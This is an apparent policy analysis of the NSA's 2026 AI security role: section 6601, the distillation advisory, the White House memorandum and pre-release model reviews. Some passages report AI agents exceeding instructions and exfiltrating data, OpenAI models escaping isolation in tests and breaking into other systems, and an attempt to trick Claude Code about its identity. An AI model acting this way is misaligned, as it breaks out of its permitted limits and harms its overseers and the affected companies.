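Section 6601 does not mention model weights or insiders. Omitting weights is probably harmless, because the NSA can hardly discuss AI theft without discussing them. Omitting insiders matters more, because the strategies have to address only "cyber threats", and the Senate bill had shown how easily Congress could ask for more. If the NSA reads its duty narrowly, it could publish sound advice on networks and say nothing about recruitment or bribery. Congress also dropped the reference to criminal groups.

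Section 6601 made collaboration voluntary for both the NSA and outsiders, whereas the House and Senate bills had required the NSA to approach companies. The director "may" work with other agencies, researchers and companies, and could legally write the guidance without visiting a laboratory. That would be unwise, since the companies know their own systems far better than the agency does. But the section also lets the director provide computing resources for joint work on the safety and security of AI models, which neither bill offered. This provision looks like a remnant of the Senate committee's test bed.

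The duty to publish is firmer, but not as firm as it seems. The director "shall publish" the guidance, but may choose which agencies, researchers and companies to share it with, "at unclassified or classified levels". On the most natural reading, a classified document shared with a handful of companies would be enough, although the word "publish" suggests that Congress expected something people could read. The law does improve on both bills by providing for updates, but only modestly, since the director "may" update the guidance and never has to.

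The guidance also depends more on the center staying open than it did under the two bills, which both assigned the work to the AI Security Center "or successor office". Section 6601 puts the duty in the center's own statute, and the director may close the center starting in December 2027. It is unclear whether the duty would continue after that.

### The missing deadlines

If the House bill had become law on 18 December 2025, its progress report would have been due on 18 March 2026 and its report on the playbook on 14 September 2026. Under the slower timetable in section 411 and the Senate bill, the dates would have been 16 June and 18 December 2026. Section 6601 sets no deadlines, so the NSA cannot be late, and the intelligence committees have no fixed date for learning what it has done. They can still call for a briefing at any time, and they authorize the agency's budget every year. Members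 of the public can do neither, and the publicly available version that the House bill called for would have been their easiest way to judge the work.

Congress has not publicly explained these cuts. An explanation would most likely appear in the *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which the two intelligence committees negotiated alongside the text and the Congressional Record (2025) published on 12 December. The statement comments on the next section of the law, about the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, but does not mention section 6601.

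The omission looks deliberate, because the negotiators used the same statement to keep other requirements that they had cut from the law, and could have kept the AI reports the same way with a sentence or two. For example, they left out the Senate authorization bill's sections on counterintelligence support for Treasury networks and on secure mobile phones for intelligence staff, but the statement directs agencies to do the work and report on it, within 270 and 90 days respectively.

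The statement also orders the executive branch to follow "all direction" in the two committees' earlier reports. This probably does not revive the reporting dates of section 411. The House committee's report mentions those dates while summarizing the section, which Congress then replaced, and its actual directions to agencies appear elsewhere and do not concern AI theft. A classified annex describes the committees' intentions in more detail, so it may contain an explanation, or even a deadline, that the public cannot read.

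One likely motive was a general wish to cut reporting requirements. The House committee's September press release listed the removal of "unnecessary reporting requirements" among the bill's achievements, and a section of the final act changes or repeals such requirements. This cannot be the full explanation, because the committees set deadlines for other AI work in the same part of the act, such as giving the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek's app from the agencies' national security systems. Perhaps the negotiators did not want to hurry the NSA, since working out how to keep a foreign state from stealing a model is a much bigger job than banning one app. The Senate bill had already left out the government project, and the House negotiators may have decided that it was not worth arguing over.

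### Contract terms for the Pentagon's AI

Elsewhere in the same defense act, Congress took a stricter approach to AI that the Pentagon buys. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for such AI, covering insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, and to bring it into the department's contracting rules. Unlike the NSA guidance under section 6601, which companies are free to ignore, the framework will be binding once it is in a company's contract, and a company that ignores it could lose the Pentagon's business. But the framework doesn't apply to developers that decline to sell to the Pentagon, or to models that a developer keeps for its own researchers. Covino and Delaney most wanted to protect those internal models, for which the NSA's voluntary guidance remains more relevant.

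## What the NSA has done since the law passed, 2026

By early December 2026, nearly a year after section 6601 became law, the NSA had not publicly identified any document as the guidance the section requires. The guidance may exist in classified form, and the law sets no deadline for it. The NSA issued or joined at least five public documents on AI security in 2026, but only one, on distillation, is mainly about foreigners copying American AI.

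| Month | Subject | Overlap with the three subjects in section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Risks in the AI supply chain | Partly the second, since a state could compromise AI through a supplier |
| April | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | Partly the first (vulnerabilities), but for users of AI |
| May | The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data | Partly the first |
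| September | Distillation by Chinese companies | All three, but for one method of copying |
| October | Incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions | Partly the third (detection, response and recovery) |

The NSA (2026) announced in a press release on 30 April that it had joined Australia's cyber security center and others in releasing the guidance on agents. The guidance is for organizations that use agents, including those in the defense sector. One danger it covers is giving an agent so many permissions that a single break-in does far more damage. The guidance is useful, but it does little to stop a thief from copying a developer's weights.

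The October document comes closer. The NSA (2026) and other agencies offered ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an outside system. If an agent moved its own model's weights, the result could be as bad as a theft, and the monitoring that detects such an agent might also detect a spy. But the agencies were mostly concerned with accidents during testing, not foreign intelligence services.

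### The advisory on Chinese distillation

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

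The six companies allegedly sent requests simultaneously through the American developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that offer many models and automatically hide details about the user. To get around American companies' bans on customers in China, they used a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

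Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so billions of tokens of distilled text would be a tiny share of a leading model's training data. But a small amount can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. The volume alone therefore does not show whether distillation was central to the companies' work or merely helpful.

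The agencies also got some details wrong. They said that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1. OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in August and September 2025, well after V3 and R1 first came out. DeepSeek later updated both, so the agencies may have combined several periods. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade anything to use it. These mistakes do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the lists of models with caution.

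None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. But China's foreign ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", AP's *China Stealing American AI?* reported. The commerce ministry called distillation a common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) has the fullest account).

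The ministry has a point about distillation in general, which the three agencies also called legitimate and useful. Its comparison is weaker, because Chinese developers offer their open models to companies everywhere, whereas the agencies accused the six of breaking American companies' terms of use and hiding who they were. Xinhua's account of the ministry's statement contains no answer to the charge about proxies. However, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that American developers themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations over training on copyrighted work.

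The agencies advised American AI companies to do three things immediately:

- detect suspicious accounts and prompts, for example by looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage
- subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less
- share information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, because each may see only a fragment of a campaign

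Sharing information is probably the most useful measure, given how the six allegedly spread their requests. Altering answers is riskier because a company that misjudges an honest customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so. The agencies also warned that the distillers already test answers for signs of tampering.

The advisory is the closest thing to public guidance under section 6601, but it doesn't clearly match what the law requires. Congress asked for guidance on theft by states and did not say whether distillation counts as theft. The agencies described private companies acting with the government's probable knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying they acted on its orders. Either the NSA reads section 6601 broadly or it issued the advisory under its general powers.

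### What the White House added

The White House addressed distillation before the NSA did so publicly. In April, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration would share intelligence about Chinese campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 5 June, President Trump gave the AI Security Center a more concrete assignment than Congress had.

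The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the NSA, through the center, and several other agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help vetting staff, and better physical security at data centers. They may also include research that companies could not do alone. RAND thought the highest security level would need such research.

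The memorandum restores much of what Congress had cut. Section 6601 mentions neither staff vetting nor distillation, and it has no deadline. But the memorandum does not require a public report on the partnerships, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies met their deadline. A later president could also cancel the memorandum, just as Trump used it to rescind the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject.

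The memorandum also calls for a plan to commission high-security computing facilities for the national security agencies. These facilities could just run models built by companies, so the plan falls well short of the government AI project that the House bill directed the NSA to describe. But they would give the government some of the secure buildings such a project would need.

### The center's new name and uncertain place

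By October the AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, though little else seems to have changed. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page still uses Nakasone's definition of AI security, about systems "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The agency also claims "decades-long" expertise in super intelligence there, so it is presumably using the term for AI in general. The center's work includes protecting models and training data from theft, but its stated purpose is still to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors.

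A reorganization of the NSA could matter more. In early September, the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). The centers would cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, and be fully operational by January 2027. Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center. The AI Security Center could end up under cybersecurity, where it would stay close to the people who advise companies, or under artificial intelligence, where it might get less attention than the agency's own use of AI.

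The House bill's phrase "or successor office" would have covered such changes. Renaming the center should make no legal difference under section 6601 either, because the duty falls on the director. He could probably also move the center intact, but dissolving it before December 2027 would be harder to defend.

### Scrutiny of unreleased models

The NSA's public advice on theft remained limited, but the agency gained a large role in examining new models. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register in June, the NSA director uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The House bill would also have let the director decide which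 AI was covered, but only to set the scope of the playbook.

Under the order, the reviews are voluntary, and nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. But in August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework for the reviews, and Conner had called it de facto licensing (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

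In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models," but he did not name them or explain how the government had stopped them. The government may have persuaded the companies rather than ordered them.

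VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it. A mathematical method is the kind of insight that is hardest to protect from theft. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

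This is very different from the role Congress wrote, in which the NSA gives advice and companies decide whether to follow it. A company may be formally free to refuse a request to delay a model, but the government can pressure it in other ways. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to restrict foreign access to one leading model.

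The reviews do benefit security. Covino and Delaney had wanted officials to know what companies' internal models could do, and an agency that has examined those models should give better advice on protecting them. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", and the encryption case supports him. But Congress and the public cannot judge decisions they never hear about. The NSA's work also includes breaking codes, so it has an interest in who learns to break encryption. Horizon reported that OpenAI and others would rather have a civilian agency evaluate models. That would reduce the conflict of interest but might leave the evaluators with less expertise in hacking.

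### The case for requirements

On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Its proposals are for the president, who can act faster than Congress.

The economic argument for this is that a company pays the full cost of its security but bears only part of the harm if security fails. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden way into a company's systems for use in a war. The company's profits do not suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the intruder. Competition with rivals that spend less on security further weakens the incentive to invest in it. Good guidance does not change either incentive, but a rule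 for all the leading companies would at least deal with the competitive pressure.

Some of the industry now agrees. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers of the most advanced models to secure the systems they control. In recent internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolation and broken into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

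RAND, which studied seven security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, warned that overly stringent requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness. Large companies like OpenAI can afford compliance departments, so their support for rules does not show that smaller firms could comply. Congress could spare small firms by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models. The effect on competitiveness is harder to avoid because foreign rivals would not have to follow the rules, though the rules would also make it harder for those rivals to steal American work.
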